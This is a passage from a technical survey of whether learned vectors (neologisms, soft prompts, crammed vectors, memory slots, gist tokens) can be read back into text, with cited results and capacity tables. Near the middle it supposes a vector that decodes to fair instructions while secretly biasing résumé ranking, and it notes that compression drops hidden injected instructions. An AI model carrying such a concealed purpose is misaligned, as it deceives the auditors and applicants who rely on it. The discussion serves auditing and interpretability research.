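Neologism learning makes it possible to ask the model what a learned vector does, because the vector is a word that can be typed into a question. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained seven new words for Gemma 3, an open Google model with four billion parameters. Each training question ended with a request like "Give me a ~word answer" and was followed by an answer with the desired property, such as being very short or flattering the user. Training changed only the new word's vector, and the model never saw a description of the property.

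They then asked the model for synonyms of the word and put twelve more open questions to it, such as what answers of this type are like. They also wrote the first few words of each reply so that the model would comply. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies to the twelve questions into one instruction.

To check these descriptions, they replaced the new word with the synonym or the instruction and measured how strongly the property appeared, a test they call plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0 is Gemma's ordinary behaviour and 100 is the level in the training examples.

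| Trained property | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 |

The long descriptions kept about 90 per cent of the average effect, far more than the translator's instructions did. But these properties are much simpler than most of the translator's tasks, and each can be stated in a short sentence.

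A high score also doesn't guarantee a correct description. The word for wrong answers was trained on answers with factual errors or fatal flaws, but its long description tells the model to reply with "a single, randomly selected word" or a random string of characters, or to refuse to engage. The score measures only whether answers are wrong, and gibberish counts as wrong, so the description scored even higher than the word itself despite describing a different kind of failure.

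The synonyms also seem to reflect the word each vector started as in training. The vectors for long, short and one-sentence answers started as "accurate", and the other four started as "single". The model gave "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini" as synonyms for the wrong-answer word, and "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" for the word that produces frequent use of "like". These are much closer to "single" than to the trained properties. The synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". However, "accurate" typed as an ordinary word scores 27 on the scale for short answers, not far below the 36 for "exact". Training the same word from several starting points would show which synonyms don't depend on the starting point.

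When asked about the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma wrongly claimed that it was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to each test question, and the average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The substitute word thus keeps part of the behaviour, even in another model, but a person would be unlikely to guess that "lack" stands for brevity. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

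The long descriptions may also be guesses. For the word that makes the model say "like" a lot, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have noticed "like" in the replies instead of relying on what the replies said about themselves. Anyone could write such a description by watching the model's behaviour, without access to the vector.

### Recovering a preference hidden in numbers

Guessing is much less of a concern when the training examples contain no visible clues. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used data from subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. They told a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to love a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers, producing 10,000 examples that look like plain numbers.

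They trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors to predict these numbers and placed it where a chatbot's system prompt normally goes. Then they asked the same model to reply "with your system prompt in double quotes and nothing else". This often worked, but sometimes the model gave a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant" or repeated the question.

To make the answers more reliable, one method builds the description one sentence at a time. The model proposes 64 first sentences, and the method puts each one in the system prompt as ordinary text. It then measures how well the model predicts 256 of the training examples with each candidate and keeps the best four. The model proposes 16 continuations for each of these, and the cycle repeats up to twelve times. The method returns the partial or complete description that gives the best predictions.

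The final text named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. When the model was given this text as its system prompt, it named that animal as its favourite in 88 per cent of answers, compared with 98 per cent with the original instruction and 4 per cent with no prompt. The text also closed about three-quarters of the gap in predicting the numbers. Sampling many complete descriptions and keeping the best did nearly as well, and also named the animal in 18 runs. Choosing among many attempts therefore seems to matter more than building descriptions sentence by sentence.

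In another method, GPT-5.4-mini, a capable OpenAI model, looked at the examples and proposed prompts over many rounds, but it never named the animal in 20 runs. Six methods that search for text directly also failed to name it. If the animal couldn't be guessed from the numbers, the description must have got it from the soft prompt. Hu and colleagues use the training data to choose among candidates, so someone with only the vectors couldn't repeat the full procedure.

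Their case was also favourable because a short written instruction had produced the data. They prove that, under mild conditions, no other text prompt predicts such data as well on average. A candidate prompt's expected loss is a fixed amount plus the KL divergence between the model's predictions under the true prompt and under the candidate, so only a prompt that gives identical predictions reaches the minimum. A correct answer in words therefore exists and can be recognised by its loss. A soft prompt trained on human-labelled examples has no original instruction to recover. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics prompt, whose effect two handwritten instructions barely reproduced, may have no short equivalent in words.

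### General-purpose describers

Some researchers train a model to answer any question about another model's hidden states. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes one such model. Its input contains the layer number, a placeholder for each hidden state, and a question in ordinary language. The hidden states are inserted at the placeholders, much as in patching. The model is trained on yes-or-no classification, predicting the text before or after the saved states, and answering questions about a system prompt.

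As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of whether a model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states can do so for soft prompts or memory slots. Such a test is possible in principle, because the target model produces hidden states from learned vectors as it does from any other input. But the training states come from ordinary text, and a soft prompt may produce states that no text would. If this worked, an auditor could ask about a specific suspicion, such as whether a résumé-ranking prompt takes the applicant's name into account, instead of hoping that a general description mentions it.

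Memory slots would make the easier first test, because a researcher could check the answers against the original text.

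## How much text can one learned vector hold, and can the model use it?

Cramming is the simplest way to test how much text a single input vector can hold. In this method, Kuratov and colleagues adjust the vector until a frozen model can write out a given text from it.

The vector starts as random numbers, and training adjusts it to make each token of the text more probable, given the vector and the preceding tokens. For the larger models and longer texts, this takes 10 to 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

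Kuratov and colleagues score the result by teacher forcing. At each position they give the model the vector and the correct earlier tokens, then check whether its most probable next token is the right one, so a mistake can't affect later positions. In greedy decoding, the model starts with only the vector and adds its own most probable token to the input at each step, so an early mistake can affect the tokens that follow.

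Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat", and the vector makes the model predict "A" as the first word but every later word correctly when given the correct words before it. Teacher forcing gives a score of five out of six, because the model is given the correct "The" before it has to predict "cat". In greedy decoding, the model continues from its own "A" and might write "A man walked into a bar", which matches none of the six words.

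### Counting the bits

Kuratov and colleagues tested 50 passages from old books at each length and counted a length as successful if the model got at least 99 per cent of the tokens right under teacher forcing. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters reached 1,568 tokens, or several printed pages. The next length they tried was 2,048, so the real limit may be somewhat higher. When they replaced the prose with random words, the model reached only 792 tokens.

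To see how good this is, they estimate how many tokens a vector could hold at most:

L ≤ (d × b) / log₂V

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, b is the number of bits per entry, and V is the vocabulary size. In this model, a vector has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Choosing one of 128,256 tokens takes about 17 bits, so the limit is roughly 3,860 tokens. This limit applies only to text in which every token is equally likely. Prose is more predictable and needs fewer bits per token, so in principle the same vector could hold far more of it.

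A fairer measure counts bits instead of tokens. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 8, its uncertainty about that token is log₂8, or 3 bits. If the vector raises the probability to 1 in 2, the uncertainty falls to 1 bit, and the vector has supplied 2. Adding these savings over the whole text gives the information gain:

information gain = uncertainty without the vector − uncertainty with the vector

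Measured this way, the gap between prose and random words nearly disappears. The vector supplied about 4,870 bits for prose and 4,540 for random words. Fan fiction published after October 2024, too late to be in the models' training data, gave 4,770 bits and the same 1,568 tokens as the old books, so the model wasn't reproducing memorized passages.

The model can reproduce a text from the vector if the text's total uncertainty, in bits, is below the model's limit. For a text above the limit, the vector still removes about the same number of bits and leaves the rest. In this model, a 4,000-bit text would fit, while a 6,000-bit text would have about 1,100 bits left over.

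| Model | Entries in the vector | Tokens of prose | Tokens of random words | Information gain, prose (bits) | Information gain, random words (bits) | Share of available bits used for prose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 | 6.7 |
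| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 | 7.4 |

The largest model's vector thus uses about 7 per cent of its 65,536 bits. Kuratov and colleagues get a higher figure because they divide the number of tokens stored by the number that would fit at 17 bits each. Their method gives about 28 per cent, but it counts every token as a full 17 bits, even those the model could nearly guess.

They also list 4,096 entries for the three-billion-parameter Llama and conclude that the largest model uses the same space much better. *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) gives 3,072 entries for the smaller model, the figure used in the table. With that figure, all three Llama models use a similar share of their space, and most of the difference in their capacity comes from vector length.

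At 17 bits each, 1,568 tokens would take about 26,600 bits. The vector supplies less than a fifth of that, and the model's knowledge of English supplies the rest. Attributing the whole decoded passage to the vector therefore overestimates how much the vector stores. It has to hold most of the information for an unusual surname, which is hard to predict, but little for a common phrase like "of the".

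The ratio of 1,568 to 1 also compares tokens with vectors, not storage sizes. On disk, the vector is slightly larger than the passage it encodes, while an ordinary compression program such as zlib would cut the passage to less than half its size. The ratio still matters because the computation needed to run a language model depends on how many positions its input has. Kuratov and colleagues put the limit for trained lossless compressors at about ten tokens per vector. Optimising a vector separately for each text therefore fits two orders of magnitude more tokens into a vector, but takes far more computation.

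Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With the smallest Llama, one vector held 512 tokens and 16 vectors held 7,168, about 88 per cent of the 8,192 that proportional growth would give. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that *The Hobbit* would fit into 128 vectors for the largest model, assuming that the shortfall from proportional growth gets no worse as vectors are added.

### Why 99 per cent can mean almost nothing

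A score of 99 per cent sounds close to perfect, but for a text of 1,568 tokens it allows 15 mistakes. Whether that matters depends on where they fall. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the experiment and let the model write freely from the vector. Their results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama vary enormously with how close training came to perfection:

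| Teacher-forced accuracy (%) | Wrong tokens per text, on average | Tokens right in greedy decoding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.1 | 15 | 0.4 |
| 99.7 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 99.96 | 0.6 | 40.4 |

In the runs that ended at 99.1 per cent, the model got the first two tokens wrong in all 50 texts. Everything it wrote afterwards followed from those errors, so almost none of it matched. The 40 per cent average in the last row is also misleading. Its standard deviation is 48.6 points, about what one would expect if four texts in ten came out perfectly and the other six failed completely. The average of 0.6 wrong tokens fits this, since most of the failed texts would then contain a single mistake.

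Tarasov and colleagues don't fully explain why the mistakes fall at the start. A likely reason is that the first tokens have little or no earlier text to help predict them, so the vector has to supply nearly all of their bits, yet the training objective gives errors there no more weight than errors in the middle. Tripling the weight on the first two tokens didn't solve the problem. The first token was then wrong in only 28 per cent of texts, but the second was still wrong in 96 per cent, and free generation got 1.5 per cent of tokens right.

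The capacity figures are still valid, because a vector that lets the model predict 99 per cent of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing holds a great deal of information about the text. But someone who had only the vector couldn't recover the text by letting the model write freely. The model would produce a different text, with no sign of the error.

### Growing the text one token at a time

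Tarasov and colleagues lengthen the text gradually. They optimise the vector until the model reproduces the first token, then add the second token and continue from the current vector. They stop when the model cannot reproduce all the tokens within a fixed number of optimisation steps. With the last vector that worked, the model predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing, including the first.

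For the largest Llama, this gave 1,438 tokens on average, with an information gain of about 4,390 bits. Both figures are close to the earlier ones, so most of the capacity remains under the stricter standard. Vectors can hold more than this, though, since the optimiser reached about 1,700 tokens when it was restricted to a 256-dimensional space. A restriction can't increase what a vector can hold, so the optimiser must have missed better vectors before.

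Tokens that the model gave a lower probability tended to take more steps to add, with a rank correlation of 0.59 between a token's improbability and its step count. This also supports the idea that capacity is a limit on bits of information.

In theory, a vector that reproduces a text perfectly under teacher forcing must also do so under greedy decoding, because each correct token gives the model the correct input for the next. The paper's main comparison accordingly gives 100 per cent for both. But according to an appendix, ordinary greedy decoding recovered only about 68 to 70 per cent of the tokens for the two models in that comparison.

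The cause is numerical. The optimiser stopped as soon as the correct token scored higher than the next most likely one, by any margin. The software processes the whole text at once during training, but during generation it processes a text that grows one token at a time. This makes it add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits of the result. When two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to reverse their ranking, and one early wrong token ruins the rest of the text.

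Tarasov and colleagues recovered most of the lost tokens by making generation use the same calculation as training. They also tried requiring the correct token to have a clear lead and giving extra weight to tokens that lagged behind. Together, these two changes made greedy decoding perfect for the largest Llama, but the vector then held only 700 tokens. So someone who controls the software can recover all 1,438 tokens exactly, but a vector that must work on any system holds considerably fewer.

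### How much depends on the model

A crammed vector is meaningful only together with the model that decodes it. To see what the model contributes, Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first few layers of several models, briefly trained each shortened model to compensate for the missing layers, and crammed texts into vectors for it. For the largest Llama, a vector held 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four, and 1,438 with all 32.

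They describe the increase as consistent, but the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 is an exception. Its first eight layers reached 455 tokens, compared with 335 for the complete model. The complete model hadn't had the extra training, which may explain the difference.

This comparison is consistent with Khashabi and colleagues' suggestion that depth amplifies small differences between input vectors. It doesn't test the suggestion directly, because it measures how much a vector can hold rather than how sharply the model responds to a small change in it.

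### An independent test

Sastre and Rosá studied the same effect under another name. They added a "memory token" with a random embedding to the vocabulary and trained only that embedding, stopping when the model reproduced one text exactly or after 3,000 steps. They took 20 English texts from a recent blog post, which the models were unlikely to have seen, and 20 Spanish texts from a university website.

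| Model | English, about 23 tokens | English, about 213 tokens | Spanish, about 237 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The figures count the texts that the model reproduced perfectly. The largest model succeeded with all 60, taking about two minutes for a typical text of 213 tokens. This is good independent support for the basic effect, though the texts are much shorter than the model's limit in the cramming experiments. Sastre and Rosá also compute accuracy with the correct earlier tokens supplied. They stopped training only once every token was right, which rules out the errors that can remain at 99 per cent accuracy. The near-ties that Tarasov and colleagues found could still cause errors when the text is generated on other software.

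The smaller models' results are harder to reconcile with the cramming experiments. On the 213-token texts, the smallest Llama got only 60 per cent of the tokens right on average, while Kuratov and colleagues report at least 99 per cent for the same size of model at 512 tokens. Nearly all of the smallest Llama's runs reached the 3,000-step limit, and the two teams used very different step sizes. The training set-up is therefore a more plausible cause of the low accuracy than lack of room, and failing to store a text doesn't prove that the text is too long.

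Sastre and Rosá hoped to use such vectors in place of retrieved documents, so that a model could answer questions about a passage without processing all of it. They couldn't get the model to use the stored information for anything except writing the passage out. They suspect that it would need further training to use the information in other ways.

### What the vector does to the rest of the model

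Tarasov and colleagues measured this problem with two multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible ending for a short passage, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. They compressed each passage or question into a vector and placed it in front of the original text, so the model still had all its usual input. If the vector meant the same to the model as the text, adding it would be like repeating the text and should do little harm.

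The largest Llama's accuracy fell from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent on HellaSwag and from 63.5 to 43.3 per cent on ARC-Easy. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on both tests. These figures include only vectors that reproduce their text perfectly under teacher forcing, so errors in the stored text can't explain the drop.

In an appendix, Tarasov and colleagues replace the text with the vector alone. SmolLM2's score fell from 52.4 to 34.6 per cent on HellaSwag, from 68.7 to 30.9 per cent on ARC-Easy, and from 36.7 to 22.9 per cent on a harder set of science questions, where 22.9 per cent is no better than guessing. The 34.6 per cent on HellaSwag may not reflect any use of the vector, since a model can sometimes pick the sensible ending without seeing the passage, and they report no score for SmolLM2 with neither the text nor the vector.

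Here the text recovered from the crammed vector is exact, but it still fails the substitution test, because replacing the vector with the text drastically changes the model's behaviour. Unusually, the text works much better than the vector, whereas Kongsomjit and colleagues' descriptions of soft prompts worked much worse than the vectors they described.

The damage is greater when the model has to write its answer. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the largest Llama answered 63.2 per cent correctly after five worked examples, but 48.1 per cent with a vector made from the examples. With a random vector in the same place, it still got 62.7 per cent, so the model can tolerate a meaningless input vector, and the harm comes from what the optimiser put in the learned one.

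When the vector was made from the examples and the question together, the score was zero, and none of the output contained an answer that the scoring program could recognise. Tarasov and colleagues treat this as a collapse of the model's abilities. A simpler explanation may be that the model recited the question instead of answering it, which would also score zero, because they trained the vector to make the model write out the prompt. They don't report what the model wrote.

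A small side experiment suggests that a model can sometimes use the text once it has written it out. Tarasov and colleagues compressed 16 passages of 32 tokens into vectors for SmolLM2 and let it write 64 tokens from each vector. Another language model judged that SmolLM2 had restored 15 of the passages adequately, and that what it wrote after them was coherent in 8 cases and relevant in 10. By then, however, the text is in the model's context as ordinary tokens, so the model doesn't need the vector to know what the text says.

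To find out where the harm arises, Tarasov and colleagues blocked other positions from attending to the vector at chosen layers. Doing this at any one of the late layers where the vector draws the most attention barely changed how well the model reproduced the text or its HellaSwag score. The heavy attention had seemed an obvious explanation for the harm, since the vector draws between 20 and 60 per cent of all attention in some layers.

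The vector lowered the HellaSwag score mainly through the early layers. Blocking the vector from the first layer upwards returned the score to normal after only the first several of the 32 layers, while the model gradually lost the ability to reproduce the text. Blocking it from the last layer downwards left the score low until the blocking reached the early layers. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2 showed the same pattern.

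The vector therefore delivers the text to the model in the early layers, which also disrupts the model's other work. None of these interventions removed the harm while keeping the text. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that cramming steers the model into producing certain tokens without giving it information it can use flexibly. The evidence for this is good for vectors trained only to reproduce a text, but it tells us little about vectors trained to help a model answer questions, because the cramming objective doesn't reward that.

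### Many vectors for one text

Kuratov and colleagues also crammed the same 64-token passages several times from different random starting points, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Every vector reproduced its passage perfectly, but vectors for the same passage were often no more alike than vectors for different passages, so comparing two vectors wouldn't show whether they hold the same text. The straight line between two successful vectors always included points that produced errors.

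Tarasov and colleagues found much the same with longer texts. They trained from the same starting vector with different step sizes. The resulting vectors were about equally good, with information gains that differed by 1 to 2 per cent, but they were about one and a half times as far from each other as from the starting point and had moved from it in nearly unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between those directions was 0.18 for the largest Llama and 0.04 for Gemma 3, where 0 means they are at right angles. These vectors aren't independent because they share a starting point, but Kuratov and colleagues got a similar result from random starts.

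In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) train two vectors from which a frozen model produces hundreds of tokens in a single pass, without building on its own earlier output. They also find many solutions for each text, but report that these form connected, local regions. This may be partly compatible with the results of Kuratov and colleagues, who tried only straight lines between solutions. A connected region can be curved, so a straight line between two of its points can pass outside it. "Local" is harder to reconcile with vectors scattered across the whole space, though the different set-ups may explain that.

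Having many vectors for one text doesn't by itself make a reading ambiguous, because a given model on given software produces exactly one text from a given vector under greedy decoding. But it does limit methods that use only a vector's position, such as nearest-token projection. If two vectors produce the same passage but point in unrelated directions, there is no reason to expect these methods to give the same answer for both.

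Learned vectors don't seem to share a simple code that a person could learn to read, either. Tarasov and colleagues looked for a small set of directions that would work for every text. For 50 texts trained together on SmolLM2, 256 shared directions were enough to store 742 tokens per vector. When they kept those directions and tried 50 new texts, each vector held only about 9 tokens. Fifty texts is a small sample, though, and training on more might produce directions that carry over to new texts.

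Two vectors that both produce the same passage could still affect the model differently when a question or another document follows, because the objective requires only that the model reproduce the passage when it starts from the vector. A direct test would cram one text into a vector many times and compare how much each resulting vector changes the model's answers to unrelated questions. Tarasov and colleagues report only averages across texts.

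This matters for Khashabi and colleagues' scenario of the biased résumé prompt. A seller could try to train a vector that makes the model write out fair instructions when a customer decodes it, but mark down certain applicants when a résumé follows. The decoded text would be complete and fluent, and would really come from the vector, without revealing the bias. Nobody seems to have tried this, but there may be plenty of room for a second purpose, since the vector uses only about 7 per cent of its bits for the longest passages and a short instruction would need far fewer.

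## How much of a compressed context can be read back?

Cramming optimises vectors for each text, but a context compressor doesn't, so how much of a text can be read back depends largely on what the compressor's training rewarded. The in-context autoencoder (ICAE) comes with a decoder because it learns to make memory slots that restore the original text. Gist tokens are trained only to lead to good answers, so recovering the original wording requires training a decoder afterwards.

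### Reading text back from memory slots

In 2023, Ge and colleagues tested ICAE on the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The decoder tried to restore each passage from 128 memory slots. They scored the result with BLEU, where 100 means identical wording, and with a stricter exact-match score, which is the share of the passage restored before the first mistake. If the first 256 tokens of a 512-token passage are right and the next is wrong, the exact match is 50 per cent, whatever comes later.

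BLEU and exact match were both close to 100 for passages of up to about 300 tokens, and began to fall beyond 400. At 500 tokens the median BLEU was still above 98, but the median exact match was only about 60 per cent. A typical 500-token passage therefore had its first mistake after about 300 tokens, though nearly all the wording after it still matched. Teacher forcing can't inflate the exact-match score, because until the first mistake the decoder's input contains the same earlier tokens with or without it.

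One published example is a restored abstract about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The phrase "large pretrained language models" lost the word "language", and "the results prove" became "the experimental evidence proves". Ge and colleagues compare these errors to the ones people make when they memorise a text. A worse error in the same sentence changes the meaning. In the original, in-context learning behaves similarly to explicit fine-tuning, but in the restored version it "behaves like us to the same extent". A reader would lose that result, even though most of the abstract is intact.

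They also tried texts that a language model can't predict:

| Text of 512 tokens | Loss | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary text with 1 added to every token's number | 1.63 | 3.5 |
| Random tokens | 4.55 | 0.2 |

The text in the middle row contains the same information as ordinary text, since anyone who knows how it was altered can reverse the change. But it reads as nonsense, so the decoder can't use what it learned about English to reconstruct it. Ge and colleagues conclude that a language model's memory works much like a person's.

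A simpler explanation may be that random text takes far more information to reproduce than ordinary text. This Llama model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a blind guess has a loss of about 10.4. With the slots, the loss on random tokens was 4.55, so the slots supplied about 8.4 bits per token, or 4,300 bits for the passage. The model's perplexity on ordinary text was about 9, so that text needs only about 3.2 bits per token, or 1,600 bits for the passage. These rough figures assume that the loss uses natural logarithms and that the random tokens were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary. The slots therefore seem to have carried more information about the random text than about the ordinary text, even though the random text's BLEU score was almost zero.

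Picking one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the decoder's own predictions supplied about four-fifths of the information needed to reproduce the ordinary text, much as they did with crammed vectors.

ICAE's reconstruction got much worse with 64 or 32 slots, and Ge and colleagues conclude that compressing text more than fourfold is difficult. Larger models did slightly better. At 128 slots, BLEU was 99.1 with the first Llama and 99.8 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

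Despite such scores, the slots were less useful than the text. After training the encoder further on questions and requests, Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers that the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave from 128 slots with those it gave from the original passage of about 512 tokens. The answers from the slots were better in 20 per cent of cases and worse in 45 per cent, and the rest were ties. With 256 slots, wins and losses were equal. The 128 slots did beat a 128-token summary by GPT-4, with 34 per cent wins to 18 per cent losses, so they seem to hold more useful information than a summary of the same length.

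The reconstruction scores come from the encoder before this further training, so they don't measure how legible the slots are in the version people would use to answer questions.

### Gist tokens and the instructions they replace

Mu and colleagues tested gist tokens in 2023 on a seven-billion-parameter Llama and Google's 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XXL. In most of their experiments, a single gist token replaced an instruction of 20 to 26 tokens. They compared each model with a version that could attend to the instruction, and asked ChatGPT which answer was better. A win rate of 50 per cent means the two are equally good.

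On new instructions similar to those in training, the gist versions won 49.7 per cent of comparisons for Llama and 46.2 per cent for FLAN-T5. On handwritten instructions, which were less like the training data, they won 45.8 and 42.5 per cent. When human judges rated 100 of the handwritten cases, the win rates were 52.3 and 40.6 per cent. One token can therefore have most of the effect of a short instruction, at least for Llama.

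Answers of equal quality can still differ. The gist version gave exactly the same output as the version with the instruction in nearly half of cases when the instruction had appeared in training, in 20 to 25 per cent of cases for unfamiliar instructions, and in about 10 per cent for the handwritten ones. Some of these differences are probably harmless changes of wording, but they still mean that the original instruction isn't a reliable guide to what the model will do with the gist token.

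Mu and colleagues also tried replacing each instruction with the first piece of its most distinctive word. For example, "Write a letter to your boss asking for an increase in salary" became "salary". On the handwritten instructions, Llama with these keywords kept 9 per cent of the gain in win rate that the full instruction gave over no instruction, while the gist token kept 85 per cent. So decoding each gist token into one keyword would miss most of what the token does, even if the keyword was right.

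Mu and colleagues describe two types of failure. In an example of the first, the instruction was to choose a category for a news headline from a list that included "Arts & Culture", and the model answered "Culture". They present this as a loss of specific details in compression, but without a decoder there is no way to check whether the gist token had lost the word "Arts" or the model had failed to copy it. In an example of the second, the model had to show how to generate a table of contents in LaTeX, a typesetting system. It wrote a few sensible lines and then repeated the heading "The Basics" for hundreds of tokens. The cause of this failure is also unclear.

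### Training a decoder afterwards

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, built such a decoder, using long documents and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model processes a document in segments of about 2,000 tokens. In the best of their three designs, gist tokens sit at regular intervals in the text, for example one after every four ordinary tokens. At each new segment, the model keeps only the gist tokens' keys and values from earlier segments.

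Deng and colleagues trained two decoders to recover the words that each gist token stands for. One was a complete eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the other was a single transformer layer. They trained both for 2,000 steps and tested them on old books. The table shows the results beside the main model's scores on answering questions using retrieved documents and on repeating an exact detail planted in a long text.

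| Ordinary tokens per gist token | Tokens recovered, one-layer decoder (%) | Tokens recovered, full decoder (%) | Questions on documents (score) | Exact recall (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | – | 61.8 | 93.9 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 77.3 | 60.6 | 40.6 |
| 8 | 19.2 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 26.9 |
| 16 | 9.6 | 19.3 | 55.4 | 13.8 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 53.1 | 11.9 |

Even when each gist token replaced only four tokens, the full decoder got nearly a quarter of the original tokens wrong. Copying four recent tokens should be easy, so Deng and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is in the gist representations themselves. This is probably because ordinary training doesn't reward the model for storing the exact words. Limited capacity can't be the cause, since a single optimised vector can hold more than a thousand tokens.

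The recovery figures are best treated as a minimum, for two reasons. First, the decoder received only one gist token at a time, whereas the main model can use all of them, and part of a phrase may be stored in a neighbouring gist token. Second, the full decoder recovered much more than the one-layer decoder from the same states, so a better decoder or longer training might recover still more.

Deng and colleagues then trained the main model with an added loss, which falls as a one-layer decoder gets better at rebuilding the few words compressed into each gist token. At four tokens per gist token, exact recall rose from 40.6 to 62.0, still far below the uncompressed model's 93.9. The score for questions on documents hardly changed (60.6 to 60.9). At 16 tokens per gist token, where compression is heavier, exact recall rose by less than one point.

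In the table, question-answering scores fall far more slowly than the share of tokens recovered. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that a rough idea of a document is often enough to answer a question about its general topic.

The model may already know some of the answers. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-billion-parameter Llama on question sets without giving it the passages. It scored 52 out of 100 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 17 on SQuAD, where the answers are usually details of a particular passage. On TriviaQA, the score was 74 with ICAE's compressed passages and 76 with the full text, so ICAE seems to lose almost nothing. On SQuAD, the scores were 63 and 88. Question answering is a weak test of a compressor when the questions are about well-known facts.

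### Which details disappear

Deng and colleagues describe three patterns in the losses from compressing text. In the first, which they call "lost by the boundary", a model with compressed context predicts words less well at the start of a segment than at the end, whereas an uncompressed model does about equally well throughout. This is probably because the model has only gist tokens to draw on at the start of a segment, and ordinary text builds up as it goes along. When the model had to begin its answer right at a boundary, it scored 32 on a set of school maths problems, compared with 51 to 52 in the main tests.

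Deng and colleagues tested what they call "lost if surprise" by planting a sentence in a document, such as one that names a person's special food. The person was either the document's subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At four tokens per gist token, the model found the food equally often in both versions, about 90 per cent of the time. At eight, it found 51 per cent of the foods that belonged to the document's subject and 36 per cent of Mr. Tree's. When the detail was an eight-digit number, the figures were 69 and 59 per cent. Only the name differed between versions, so the compressor was more likely to drop the same detail when it was out of place.

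This is a problem for anyone who reads compressed memory to look for something unusual, such as an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, because the compressor is most likely to lose out-of-place sentences. A hidden instruction may do no harm, though, if the model can't recover it either.

"Lost along the way" concerns exact copying. Deng and colleagues planted 32-character identifiers and counted how often the model repeated the first four characters correctly, and how often all 32. Without compression, the two rates were about the same. With compression, the model got all 32 right less than half as often as the first four. A low error rate per character can produce such a drop. If each character after the first four had a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, all 28 would be right only about half the time.

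### Why 95 per cent accuracy can miss the point

A score that counts every token equally doesn't register which tokens were lost. As an illustration, take this invented passage of 40 tokens, counting each word or number as one token:

> The patient arrived at the clinic on Monday with a mild fever. The doctor prescribed 50 milligrams of the drug twice a day for 14 days and asked her to come back if the fever had still not gone down.

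Suppose a decoder rebuilds the passage perfectly except that it writes "500 milligrams" and "4 days". It gets 38 of the 40 tokens right, or 95 per cent, but a nurse who relied on it would give ten times the dose for less than a third of the time. Suppose another decoder writes "came to" for "arrived at", "slight" for "mild" and "told" for "asked". It gets only 36 tokens right, or 90 per cent, but every fact is correct. Token accuracy scores the dangerous version higher, and BLEU probably would too, because it also counts matching words.

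Asking how much of the drug, how often and for how long would distinguish the two versions. The first decoder would get one answer right and the second would get all three.

*When Less is More* (2026) reports this kind of mismatch in real compressors. The experimenters trained compressors of nine sizes, from 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, at three compression ratios, and used the same eight-billion-parameter Llama as the decoder in nearly all their tests. Besides BLEU, they scored answers to two types of questions. One type uses passages that alter a known fact, such as one in which Einstein was born in France. The right answer about his birthplace is then France, but a model that relies on its general knowledge will choose Germany. The other type asks about relations, such as whether the doctor called the nurse or the reverse.

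| Compressor (billions of parameters) | Tokens per vector | BLEU | Altered facts correct (%) | Relations correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4) | 4 | 94 | 84 | 83 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 4 | 97 | 74 | 69 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 4 | 90 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3.2 (90) | 4 | 97 | 71 | 64 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 16 | 86 | 83 | 83 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 16 | 85 | 67 | 66 |
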